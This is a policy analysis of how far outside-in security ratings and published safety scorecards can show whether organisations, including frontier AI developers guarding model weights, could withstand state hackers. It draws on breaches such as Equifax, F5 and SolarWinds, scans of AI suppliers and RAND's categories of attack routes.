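Tests of ratings so far reveal little about state spying, because they rely on breach records that consist mostly of crime. The main public evidence on state-level attackers is a small number of intrusions that victims, investigators or governments have described in some detail. These accounts can help show how the attackers got in and whether a rater scanning the victim beforehand could have noticed the weakness they used.

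### Equifax: a public website with a known flaw

In 2017 intruders copied the personal data of about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, the US government later indicted four members of China's military for the theft. Harvard's Belfer Center identifies their unit as the 54th Research Institute.

The attackers entered through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. Equifax had built it with Apache Struts, a free software package. A critical flaw in Struts became public in March 2017, and the House Oversight Committee (2018) found that the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax about it almost at once. On 9 March the company's security team forwarded the alert to more than 400 people and told them to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the dispute website. The attackers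 broke in on 13 May, about nine weeks later, and Equifax did not discover them until 30 July.

A rater therefore had nine weeks to notice the flaw. Any scanner could find the public site, but finding the flaw was harder because Struts is a component inside the application, and its version usually does not appear in the server's reply to a scan. The surest way to detect the flaw from outside was to send a request that triggered it, which comes close to the attack testing that Bitsight rules out. Equifax's former chief executive told Congress that the company's own scans had missed the flaw that March, and an ordinary rating scan might well have missed it too.

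Once inside, the attackers benefited from faults that no outsider could see. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to other systems. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes the committee's staff, who blamed the scale of the theft partly on the lack of network segmentation. Equifax also did not notice the data leaving, because a certificate that let it inspect encrypted traffic had expired 19 months before it discovered the breach. Raters count expired certificates only on public servers, and this one was on internal monitoring equipment.

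The expired public certificates that Krebs on Security found at Equifax in 2018 fit the raters' assumption of a common cause. But the site found them after the breach, when it already had a reason to look closely at Equifax.

Before news of the breach, MSCI, which rates companies for investors, had given Equifax zero out of ten for privacy and data security and cut its overall rating to the lowest level, according to the legal news site JD Supra. MSCI cited a 2016 breach of employee tax and salary data and warned of a high risk of data theft. MSCI's assessment was a good call, but it appears to rest on Equifax's policies and past breaches rather than on scans, so it is not an outside-in rating in Bitsight's sense. Krebs on Security had no outside-in score for Equifax and said it was unfortunate that the picture FICO had sent out by mistake did not include one.

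Equifax's *How We're Measured* reports that in March 2021, less than four years after the breach, the company's Bitsight rating was higher than those of 97 per cent of the 1,000 largest American firms. Equifax may well have earned that rating by improving its defences. The rating does not establish how the company would fare against another military unit, because no comparable attack on the improved network is on record.

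### F5: a device exposed to the internet

F5 makes equipment and software that direct traffic to large organisations' applications and protect those applications. In October 2025 it disclosed that state hackers had kept long-term access to its systems and had copied parts of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 said it learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. The Stack (2025) noted that it did not say when the attackers first got in.

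The best available account of how the hackers got into F5 comes from unnamed people whom the company had briefed. They told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. They also said F5 told customers that its employees had not followed the security guidelines it gives to customers. F5 declined to comment. Others familiar with the matter attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless. The anonymous account of the entry is weaker evidence than a congressional inquiry, but F5 had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

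If the account is right, the attackers used the kind of weakness that raters look for. BIG-IP devices are easy to find from outside. *Threat Brief* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports that the company's scanning product could identify more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP devices exposed to the internet. Many of these devices exist to receive public traffic, so exposure is not in itself a fault. To identify a weakness, a rater would have to find an outdated version or a management interface reachable from the public internet. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* advises customers never to expose that interface in this way, but it does not say that F5's own was exposed.

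Even if a scan had found the device, F5's overall grade might hardly have changed. SecurityScorecard's *F5 Networks Security Rating*, a public page archived in May 2025, lists 123,000 internet addresses for F5. Because raters adjust for size, one vulnerable device in a network that large would have little effect on the score. Customers would probably have learned of the device only if they received the individual finding, which they could then have asked F5 about.

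The archived page shows no grade, so it doesn't reveal how SecurityScorecard rated F5 at the time, but it does show that 1,154 companies were monitoring F5 through the service. According to Bloomberg, the intruders had been inside F5 for well over a year by then.

The intruders also gave outsiders little to notice after they got in. One of Bloomberg's sources said they moved to the virtual machines on which F5 ran other systems and then stayed almost silent for more than a year. Attackers do this to outlast the victim's logs, the records of who did what on a network, which many companies delete after about a year. The malware used against F5, Brickstorm, is designed for quiet, long-term access, and a rater's sinkholes would probably miss it.

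### SolarWinds and Microsoft: trust that attackers could misuse

In the 2020 SolarWinds operation, the attackers reached their targets through Orion, a SolarWinds program for managing computer networks that the targets had good reason to trust. The attackers got into the company's software build system, which turns source code into the finished program, and inserted a backdoor into Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and sent out as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered software, and the attackers went on to break into a much smaller group, including nine US federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

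A scan of one of those agencies in the spring of 2020 could not have revealed the backdoor, because the update carried a valid signature and nobody outside the operation knew to look for it. Raters reward prompt updating, but in this case it gave customers the backdoor sooner.

SolarWinds itself is a less clear case. The company could not say for certain how the attackers first entered its network, so nobody can tell whether a scan would have found the opening. At least one lapse was visible from outside. In 2019 a security researcher told SolarWinds that a password for one of its file servers was in a public code repository, but no inquiry has shown that the attackers used it. The exposed password may be a sign of carelessness that also affected the build system, or just a mistake of the kind an investigator could find at most software companies.

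In 2023, attackers whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every request. Microsoft signs its tokens with a secret key, and its mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can make a token for another person's account without knowing the password. The attackers opened mailboxes this way at more than 20 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments.

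The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to investigate major incidents, examined the theft in 2024 and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had not retired the old key, and a further error let that key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open the mailboxes of government agencies. Both faults were inside Microsoft's systems, and a scan of its public login pages would have shown a service that worked normally. The attackers did not need a weakness in the agencies' own servers, because Microsoft hosted their mail. Microsoft could not establish how the attackers had obtained the key.

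An expert with access to Microsoft's key management could have found the old key, and someone who compared SolarWinds' finished program with its source code could have found the backdoor. Neither weakness was detectable from the public internet.

The F5 intrusion could still lead to a similar problem. F5 said it had no evidence that the attackers had altered its source code or its build and release systems. But Insurance Journal reports that security experts worried the attackers could search the stolen code for flaws that would give them new ways into customers' networks. Customers could not find such a flaw by scanning for known vulnerabilities, because it would not yet be on any public list.

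### A supplier with a flaw and customers without one

An espionage case from 2025 involved two weaknesses, only one of which was visible from outside. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how UNC5221, a group that Mandiant links to China, broke into a provider of online software. The group used SQL injection, which involves entering database commands into a website's input fields. It then misused an account that the provider held in Microsoft's cloud to enter customers' systems, and looked for files on American national security and international trade. Mandiant does not name the provider or its customers.

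A thorough test of the provider's website might have found the flaw, but a scan that only reads version numbers would not have. The customers could have had perfect scores, because the attackers came in through an account that the customers had authorised. Mandiant also found two other espionage groups that entered service providers to steal their customers' data. One was linked to China, and the other was probably a unit Mandiant calls APT44. A rater can also rate suppliers, as Hu and colleagues did in their forecasts, but it would need to know which suppliers have access to the customer's important systems, and a public scan rarely reveals that.

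### How most intrusions begin

Incident-response firms publish yearly counts of how attackers get in. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025, while Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines data on more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurance brokers.

| Way in | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 31% |
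| Phishing | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) | 16% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Third parties | 5% | 48% |

Mandiant and Verizon report similar figures for software flaws. Their figures for third parties differ mostly because Mandiant counts intrusions that began with access to another organisation, while Verizon counts all breaches that involved a third party. *M-Trends 2026* separately counts attackers who took over access that another group had already gained, and these make up a further 10 per cent.

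Attackers use stolen credentials to move around a network as well as to enter it, so these credentials matter more than their share of first entries suggests. In Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026), weaknesses in how organisations manage identities played a material role in almost 90 per cent of investigations. An outside rater can see a login page and perhaps an old leaked password, but not who holds a working password.

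These figures combine spies and criminals, and only an older figure shows how spies in particular got in. According to a summary of Verizon's 2025 report by the security company DomainTools (2025), attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in about 70 per cent of breaches motivated by espionage, compared with 20 per cent of all breaches. Espionage is the closest available measure of state activity, though companies also spy on one another.

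Verizon's summary for 2026 does not repeat this split, but it does give the share of espionage and the share of exploited flaws for six large sectors:

| Sector | Breaches with an espionage motive | Breaches that began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 33% | 40% |
| Education | 21% | 34% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% |
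| Health care | 2% | 20% |

In the two sectors with little espionage, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in about a fifth of cases. In the other four, the share is a third or more. This fits the older figure but supports it only indirectly, because ransomware gangs also exploit flaws and a factory may run more outdated software than a bank.

States therefore often enter through the systems that raters scan. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network made up 22 per cent of the targets of exploitation in Verizon's 2025 data, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, explains part of their appeal to attackers in a separate summary, also titled *M-Trends 2026*. Such devices usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install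 on laptops and servers, so an intruder there is hard to notice from within. An outside scan can at least find the device, so scanning is more useful here than for most internal weaknesses.

### When a scan can recognise the flaw

A scanner must find the device and also recognise that it has a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the product's maker has released a fix. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations all affected internet-facing business software. Mandiant reports that attackers used all three as zero-days, although it is less certain about the one in Oracle's product.

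At least four groups had probably used the flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business applications, before SAP released a fix in April 2025. Six more groups, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups, used it afterwards. Before April, a rater could have seen that a company ran NetWeaver on the public internet, but it had no reason to mark the server down for this flaw. Once the fix was out, the rater could have scanned for servers that still lacked it, which could have warned companies about the six later groups but not the first four.

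Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers first exploited flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before a fix appeared. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months would lengthen that average considerably, so it can mislead. But many intrusions clearly begin before a scanner can recognise the flaw. A rater can still penalise a company for exposing more systems than it needs to, which increases its risk from both known and unknown flaws.

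Organisations repair flaws slowly, which leaves a long period in which scans do help. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, and took a median of 43 days to fix one completely. At Equifax the flaw remained open for 145 days, but nine weeks had been enough for the attackers to get in. Many companies that never suffered a state intrusion would have looked just as vulnerable on a scan.

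### Why these cases give no hit rate

These four intrusions do not show how often a scan could give warning, because they are famous cases that illustrate different ways in. Counting Equifax and F5 as intrusions a scan could have warned of, and SolarWinds and Microsoft as ones it could not, gives a rate of 50 per cent. Replacing SolarWinds with another case of an unpatched server would raise it to 75 per cent.

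Even a complete list of known state intrusions would not solve the problem, because it would omit those that nobody detected. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note, which spies have no reason to send. Intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases, and these figures exclude any spies who were never found.

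Intruders who escape detection may also use different routes from those who are caught. Suppose that states break into 40 companies, 20 through flaws that a scan could have found and 20 by routes that a scan would miss. If defenders detect 15 of the first group and only 5 of the second, three quarters of the known cases will involve a visible flaw, although the true share is half. Known cases could also understate the share, because a dramatic supply-chain attack attracts inquiries and headlines, while a company breached through an unpatched server may repair it and tell nobody.

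Even after a company discovers an intrusion, its investigators may never learn how it began. Mandiant's percentages cover only the cases where investigators identified the entry route. Kutscher warns that intruders using Brickstorm have stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. The record of the first entry has gone by the time anyone looks. The longest espionage operations are therefore especially likely to be missing from the statistics on entry routes. The theft of Microsoft's key is also unexplained, even though it led to one of the most closely investigated intrusions on record.

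The cases also lack a comparison group. An investigator who knows that a company was breached will search its public systems for a cause, and a large network nearly always has some weakness to find. Judging whether that weakness was a useful warning requires knowing how many other companies had it and were not breached. If 5,000 companies ran an equally outdated server and a state broke into ten of them, a warning based on the server would have flagged all ten victims, along with 4,990 companies that the state did not breach.

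Old grades could help to answer this, but few are public. Under the 2017 principles, raters do not publicise individual ratings, so a grade from before an intrusion usually becomes known only if someone leaks it or has a reason to advertise it. A rater may publicise the low grade it gave a later victim but not mention a victim it had graded A. A fair test would take the stored grades of every comparable company on a fixed date and match them with a list of later state intrusions, including those that victims never disclosed. Raters have the grades, but probably only intelligence agencies have anything close to a complete list of the intrusions.

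## What outsiders have measured at AI companies

Outsiders have mostly measured weaknesses at AI companies, not intrusions. They have scanned public systems, searched public code for leaked keys, and graded companies' published safety documents. The scans cover thousands of firms, most of them small. The document-based scorecards cover the frontier developers but contain very little about how those developers protect their model weights.

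### A scan of 18,160 AI suppliers

The rater Black Kite published a study of the AI supply chain on 10 November 2026. Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, reports that Black Kite scanned 18,160 companies from outside, all with AI at the core of their product. These are its main results:

| Finding | Share of suppliers |
|---|---|
| Weak protection against forged email | 61.7% |
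| Unusual network activity | 44.3% |
| At least one critical unpatched vulnerability | 34.2% |
| Above Black Kite's critical threshold for ransomware risk | 29.7% |
| A flaw on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use | 9.8% |
| Employee logins in records stolen by malware | 6.8% |
| Addresses that appear in reports of botnet activity | 6.5% |

Black Kite inferred the critical vulnerabilities from version numbers and did not test whether an attacker could exploit them. Software makers sometimes fix an old version without changing its number, so a scanner may flag a server that is no longer vulnerable. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's chief research and intelligence officer, therefore calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

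Black Kite checked how often the flags were right for one flaw, Rapid Reset. The flaw lets an attacker knock a service offline, but only if the server has HTTP/2, a version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, switched on. Version numbers alone pointed to 2,902 companies, which Black Kite then tested for HTTP/2. It confirmed that 963 were exposed and found HTTP/2 off on every system it checked at another 1,059. It could not verify the remaining 880 because they were behind content delivery networks. Of the 2,022 companies it could check, 48 per cent were exposed.

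If that share held for every critical vulnerability, about 16 per cent of the suppliers, rather than 34.2 per cent, would have one that an attacker could use. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because Rapid Reset depends on a feature that companies can switch off, and other flaws may not depend on one. Dikbiyik called it "the stricter case" and did not describe a similar test for the other findings.

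Rapid Reset also inflates the count of companies with flaws that attackers are known to use. Black Kite found at least one such flaw at 1,771 companies, or at 1,001 (5.5 per cent) when Rapid Reset is excluded. The lower figure is more relevant to theft, since attackers can use Rapid Reset to take services offline but not to expose data.

Black Kite sells both ratings and the continuous supplier monitoring that its report recommends. Dikbiyik nonetheless acknowledged the data's limits, describing the botnet and network-activity findings as "leads for a conversation, not verdicts". Some insurers seem to treat Black Kite's data as more than leads. He also said that several use it in underwriting and that some set a minimum score for covering a company.

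### How few of them train frontier models

Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount have ten employees or fewer. Frontier developers are rare even among the most prominent AI firms. Newcomer's *The AI 100*, a list of promising private AI companies, classes only 9 per cent of them as large, research-heavy model companies, though these account for 55 per cent of the combined valuation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by an American non-profit, covers nine leading developers worldwide.

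Even if Black Kite scanned all nine companies, they would make up one in 2,000 of the suppliers in its study. If none of them had a critical vulnerability at first and all of them later did, the headline figure of 34.2 per cent would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. The figure mainly reflects the many small firms from which a business might buy an AI product, and the companies that states have most reason to steal from barely affect it.

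Black Kite's breakdowns by company type and size are more relevant to frontier developers, but one suggests a low rate of stolen employee logins and the other a high rate. By type, it found stolen logins at 4.1 per cent of model and platform developers, compared with 13.9 per cent of data and labelling companies and 19.9 per cent of cloud solution providers. By size, it found them at 60 per cent of companies with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 1.7 per cent of those with ten or fewer. A frontier developer is usually both a model developer and a large company, so neither the 4.1 per cent nor the 60 per cent figure is a good estimate for it.

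Larger companies have more computers that malware can infect, as Dikbiyik acknowledged, and Black Kite has not calculated a rate per employee. A stolen login may also no longer work. Black Kite checks whether the mailbox linked to it still receives mail, which shows that the account exists but not that the password is valid. The share of companies with a critical vulnerability varied much less between types of company. It was about one in three in every category, so this measure barely distinguishes a model developer from a labelling firm.

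Grades for named developers would be more useful than these averages, but raters' public pages do not always show them. SecurityScorecard's *OpenAI Inc Security Rating*, in a copy from July 2025, lists about 1,000 internet addresses for OpenAI and shows that 656 companies were monitoring it. The page gives OpenAI's industry, founding year and approximate number of employees, but no letter grade. It also invites companies to display a free badge to impress prospective customers. Developers with good grades have more reason to do so than those with poor ones, so grades that developers publish themselves would give too favourable a picture of the group.

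### Keys left in public code

Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code that anyone can read, and a scan of a company's own addresses will not find them. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz, which sells cloud security products, looked for such secrets at the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms that includes Anthropic. It covered those with a presence on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and found verified secrets at 65 per cent of them, or roughly 30 companies.

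Besides the current version of each company's code, the researchers searched earlier versions, deleted copies, and logs of automated tasks. GitHub keeps all of these, and any of them may contain a key that somebody has since removed from the main project. The researchers also searched employees' personal accounts, which meant applying asset attribution to people instead of internet addresses. They found likely employees among a company's followers and code contributors, and through related accounts on other websites, and then confirmed their identities.

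The method can find leaks at companies with almost nothing to scan. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code of its own and only 14 members in its GitHub organisation. Another had 60 public projects and 28 members but no leak, which Wiz attributes to good management of secrets.

The 65 per cent figure includes any company with at least one verified leaked secret, regardless of what that secret gives access to. The study does not compare AI companies with other young software firms, so it cannot show that AI companies are more careless. It also does not name most of the companies that leaked secrets, so readers cannot tell whether any frontier developer was among them. The individual cases are more informative because they show what an outsider could have reached.

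In the most serious case, Wiz researchers found an access token for Hugging Face, a website where companies store and share models. The token was in a deleted copy of a project and gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. Other leaked keys, for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, exposed the training data of many private models.

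If the token allowed downloads, a stranger could have copied the weights of those models without breaking into anything. The size of the files would have given little protection, since a hosting service is built to deliver large files to anyone with a valid token. The case shows that a company with well-maintained servers can still lose its models through one carelessly copied key. It does not show that any frontier model was at risk, because the report does not describe what the 1,000 models could do.

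Two companies agreed to be named, and Wiz reports that both fixed their leaks promptly. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, had leaked keys to its own monitoring platform. Some of them let the holder manage the company's account and list its members. A spy could use such a list to choose whom to deceive or bribe. ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generating models, had left a business-level key to its service in a plain-text settings file. Such a key would normally let a stranger use the models, which is much less serious than copying the weights.

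Outsiders can observe how a company responds to a warning without guessing at its internal network, and the response is directly relevant to how long a known leak stays open. Almost half of the researchers' reports either did not reach the company or received no answer, and many companies had no official channel for such reports. A missing reply is ambiguous, however, because a company may fix the fault without answering.

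In March 2026, attackers tampered with the open-source AI tool LiteLLM, and their altered version stayed online for 40 minutes. According to Hinton, the AI data provider Mercor installed it and later reported a breach. Raters that scan every ten days would probably have missed those 40 minutes, and a scan rarely shows which components a program contains. Because Mercor supplies data, the case is more relevant to the training data and methods that a developer may share with a contractor than to model weights.

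Black Kite's scan did find some tools of this kind that were reachable from the internet. Black Kite reported a known exploited flaw in n8n, which links programs into automated workflows, at 93 AI companies. Hinton notes that such tools store the credentials that connect AI to other systems. An intruder who takes over an n8n server could therefore gain access to much more than that server. An outside scan cannot show which credentials the server holds or whether any of them give access to model weights.

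All of these methods are designed to find ways into a company, so they do not measure the problem behind the 2026 incidents in which developers' own AI agents reached outside systems.

### Which company's addresses lead to the weights

In the Hugging Face case, the token was on GitHub's servers and the models were on Hugging Face's, so a scan of the company's own addresses would have missed both. Some frontier developers present a similar problem on a much larger scale because they rent the computers on which they train and run their models. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, says that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control data centres or cloud platforms and get their computing power through long-term partnerships.

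This probably helps explain why SecurityScorecard listed only about 1,000 addresses for OpenAI, compared with 123,000 for F5. Address registries and routing data normally link a rented training cluster to its provider. Raters can often trace a rented web server to its user through its domain name or certificate, but a training cluster serves no public website and needs neither, so nothing would connect it to the developer.

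Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1,000 internet addresses of its own, for its website, offices and email, and keeps its weights on machines rented from a provider with five million addresses. A rater could give the developer an A after examining only the 1,000 addresses and none of the machines that hold the weights. If one of the rented machines had a vulnerable service, the rater would count it, if at all, as one fault among the provider's five million addresses, which would barely lower the provider's grade. Both companies could therefore have excellent grades while the weights were exposed.

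Adding the provider's grade to the developer's would not solve this. The provider usually controls the building, the hardware and the software that separates its customers, while the developer decides which employees and programs may read the weights. Weights can be stolen because either company made a mistake, or because the two misunderstood which of them was responsible for a safeguard. A developer may also store copies with several providers. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so an average of the providers' grades would overstate the developer's security.

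Developers inside large technology companies have the reverse problem. These companies control data centres and cloud platforms, as Hindustan Times notes, so a rater can attribute many more machines to them. But a grade for Google covers search, email, advertising and servers rented to other businesses as well as Google DeepMind, and the systems that hold its AI models would make up a small part of the score. Carelessness at DeepMind might therefore hardly affect the grade, which could fall because of a careless team in another division.

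A rater could solve part of this problem if the developer and its providers supplied a list of the relevant machines. But the rater would then depend on their cooperation, and it still couldn't scan the machines that store weights if they aren't connected to the public internet.

### Scorecards built from documents

Some organisations grade developers on what they publish instead of scanning their systems. These scorecards avoid the attribution problem, because a company's safety policy applies wherever its computers are. But they depend on how much the company discloses and whether it does what it promises.

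The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. No company scored higher than C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

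None of the 37 indicators directly measures how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, such as whether a model could help hackers. A company could do this carefully and still store its model carelessly. The indicator on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults, likewise concerns problems in how models behave.

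Security does come up in one indicator, called risk treatment, which covers a company's measures to control access to its models as well as its measures against misuse. The evidence consists of published commitments:

- **Google DeepMind** ties its commitments to RAND's scale. It recommends a level it calls SL2+ for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or harmful manipulation. For models that accelerate AI research it recommends SL3, and for models that automate it, SL4. It adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND attached to each level.
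- **Anthropic** promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, for models that could help to make known types of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that automate research, it lists exploring new security methods among its planned practices.
- **OpenAI** requires security controls once a model reaches the capability level it calls "High".
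- **DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud** have no published safety framework, but they signed a Chinese set of commitments that includes penetration tests and encryption of operational data.
- **Mistral** has no published framework either, but it signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which mention robust security controls for unreleased weights.

The experts praised Google DeepMind's commitments, which are the easiest to compare with a class of attacker. But they gave its safety framework a lower grade than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because that grade also covers matters such as who can stop a release. The table shows the index's grades alongside security scores from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman.

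| Developer | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety framework, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Preparation for extreme security, AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 3% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 5% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 0% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | not covered |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | not covered |
| xAI | F | D | 0% |
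| DeepSeek | F | F | 0% |
| Mistral | F | F | not covered |

Security has little influence on the index's overall grade. It is only part of the risk treatment indicator, which is one of four indicators in one of six areas. The experts could weight indicators as they liked, but with equal weights risk treatment would contribute one twenty-fourth of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, which is less than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

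### What silence costs a company

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that only discloses little. Its experts handled this differently when they graded whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation there.

Companies can also lose marks directly for not answering the institute's survey, because answering is one of the indicators. The institute sent the 35 questions to all nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. The survey gave companies a chance to fill gaps in the public record, but 16 of the questions were about whistleblowing and the rest were under headings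 on outside testing, internal use of models, and general safety practices, so a company that had invested heavily in protecting its weights would have had little opportunity to get credit for it.

A document-based scorecard would rank a hypothetical developer that publishes a detailed plan to reach SL4, but has not started work on it, above one that keeps its weights on isolated machines and publishes nothing for fear of helping attackers. The higher-ranked developer's weights would nevertheless be easier to steal. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful because it cannot verify individual claims.

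It is still reasonable to penalise companies for withholding some kinds of information. A map of the internal network would help an attacker, but saying whether the company aims to stop criminal gangs or intelligence agencies reveals very little. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the institute showed its experts for reference, are asked to specify in a security goal which attackers they intend to stop. If a company withholds even that, customers and governments cannot judge whether its goal matches the threat.

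Companies can also change their published goals. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Those pledges were not about security, but the changes are a reason to be cautious about any grade that treats a commitment as evidence of practice.

### A standard nobody meets and one that nearly everyone does

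AI Lab Watch is one of the few scorecards with a separate score for security. The score is based on whether a company is preparing so that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, it can protect its weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. This standard is close to RAND's definition of SL5. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic scored 3 per cent, and the other five companies, including Microsoft, scored zero.

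Stein-Perlman bases the scores on public information and calls them "largely judgment calls", so the difference between 3 and 5 per cent means little. Low scores were also likely, since RAND had judged SL5 out of reach the year before. The test shows how far all the companies were from publicly demonstrating preparations for the strongest attackers. It cannot distinguish a developer that would stop a criminal gang from one that would not, because both could score zero.

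Security makes up 12 per cent of the total score in AI Lab Watch, probably a larger share than in the other index. The security scores were so low that they hardly affected the ranking, contributing about 0.6 of Google DeepMind's 21 points and 0.4 of Anthropic's 27.

A much easier test is whether a company's safety policy mentions protecting model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 11 published policies cover security for model weights, while nine set capability thresholds. Nearly all the policies pass this test, so a promise to protect weights does little to distinguish one developer from another.

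A more useful test would be based on which attackers a company claims it can stop today. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. Those attackers correspond roughly to RAND's SL3, although SL3 also includes disgruntled employees. According to the post, SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals who stole weights might publish them, but real assurance of safety would require SL5.

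## What outside signals can say about defence against a state

Anthropic's claim to stop most attackers extends to some that work for a state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which includes state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" but excludes those that devise a new kind of attack. Other developers promise less, and some have made no public commitments about security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A customer or government may want to know whether a developer could withstand a state that had singled it out. An outside-in rating can help with this only if the routes the state might take leave external signals.

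### How much of each attack route an outsider can observe

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a developer's model weights, grouped into nine categories. RAND did not consider which of them an outsider could check, so the last column of this table is an editorial judgement based on how raters describe their methods.

| Category | What it includes | What an outsider can observe |
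|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Flaws that are public, and flaws that only the attacker knows | Much about public flaws on exposed servers, almost nothing about unknown ones |
| Misusing credentials | Deceiving staff, guessing passwords, using leaked ones | A little: leaked records, login pages, email protection |
| Going around the main defences | Misconfiguration, poorly protected copies, secondary ways to log in | A little: only mistakes on the public internet |
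| Suppliers | Equipment, software and vendors | A little: the suppliers' own public systems |
| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers | A little: exposed AI tools and public access to the model |
| Undermining access control | Flaws or backdoors in the systems that decide who may log in | Almost nothing |
| Reaching isolated data | Crossing into disconnected networks, wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off | Almost nothing |
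| Physical access | Break-ins and tampering with devices | Almost nothing |
| People | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | Almost nothing |

A rater can therefore observe only part of one category in much detail. This would matter less if states had to use the routes a rater can see, so it matters which attackers can use which routes.

RAND asked experts to score each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed by that route against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means any step that helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. Counting the routes with a score of 3 or more gives these totals:

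| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Routes with a score of 3 or more, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (SL1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | At least 3 |
| Opportunistic professional (SL2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | At least 5 |
| Crime syndicate or insider (SL3) | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee's access | At least 19 |
| Leading institution, standard operation (SL4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | At least 28 |
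| Strongest state, top-priority operation (SL5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | At least 35 |

The three routes that score 3 for amateurs are attacking software its owner has not updated, deceiving staff, and using exposed credentials. Raters collect at least some signals about all three, so they check roughly the right things for defence against the weakest attackers. For top-priority state operations, eight of the nine categories contain at least one route with the maximum score of 5. In the ninth, undermining access control, the highest score is 4. Even if a developer closed every opening a rater could find, a state running such an operation would still have most of its routes.

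RAND counts eight attack routes that are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, although its table of scores shows at least nine. They include getting an agent hired, evading the controls on a building's doors, and picking up the signals that equipment gives off. Raters collect nothing that would indicate how well a developer resists any of them.

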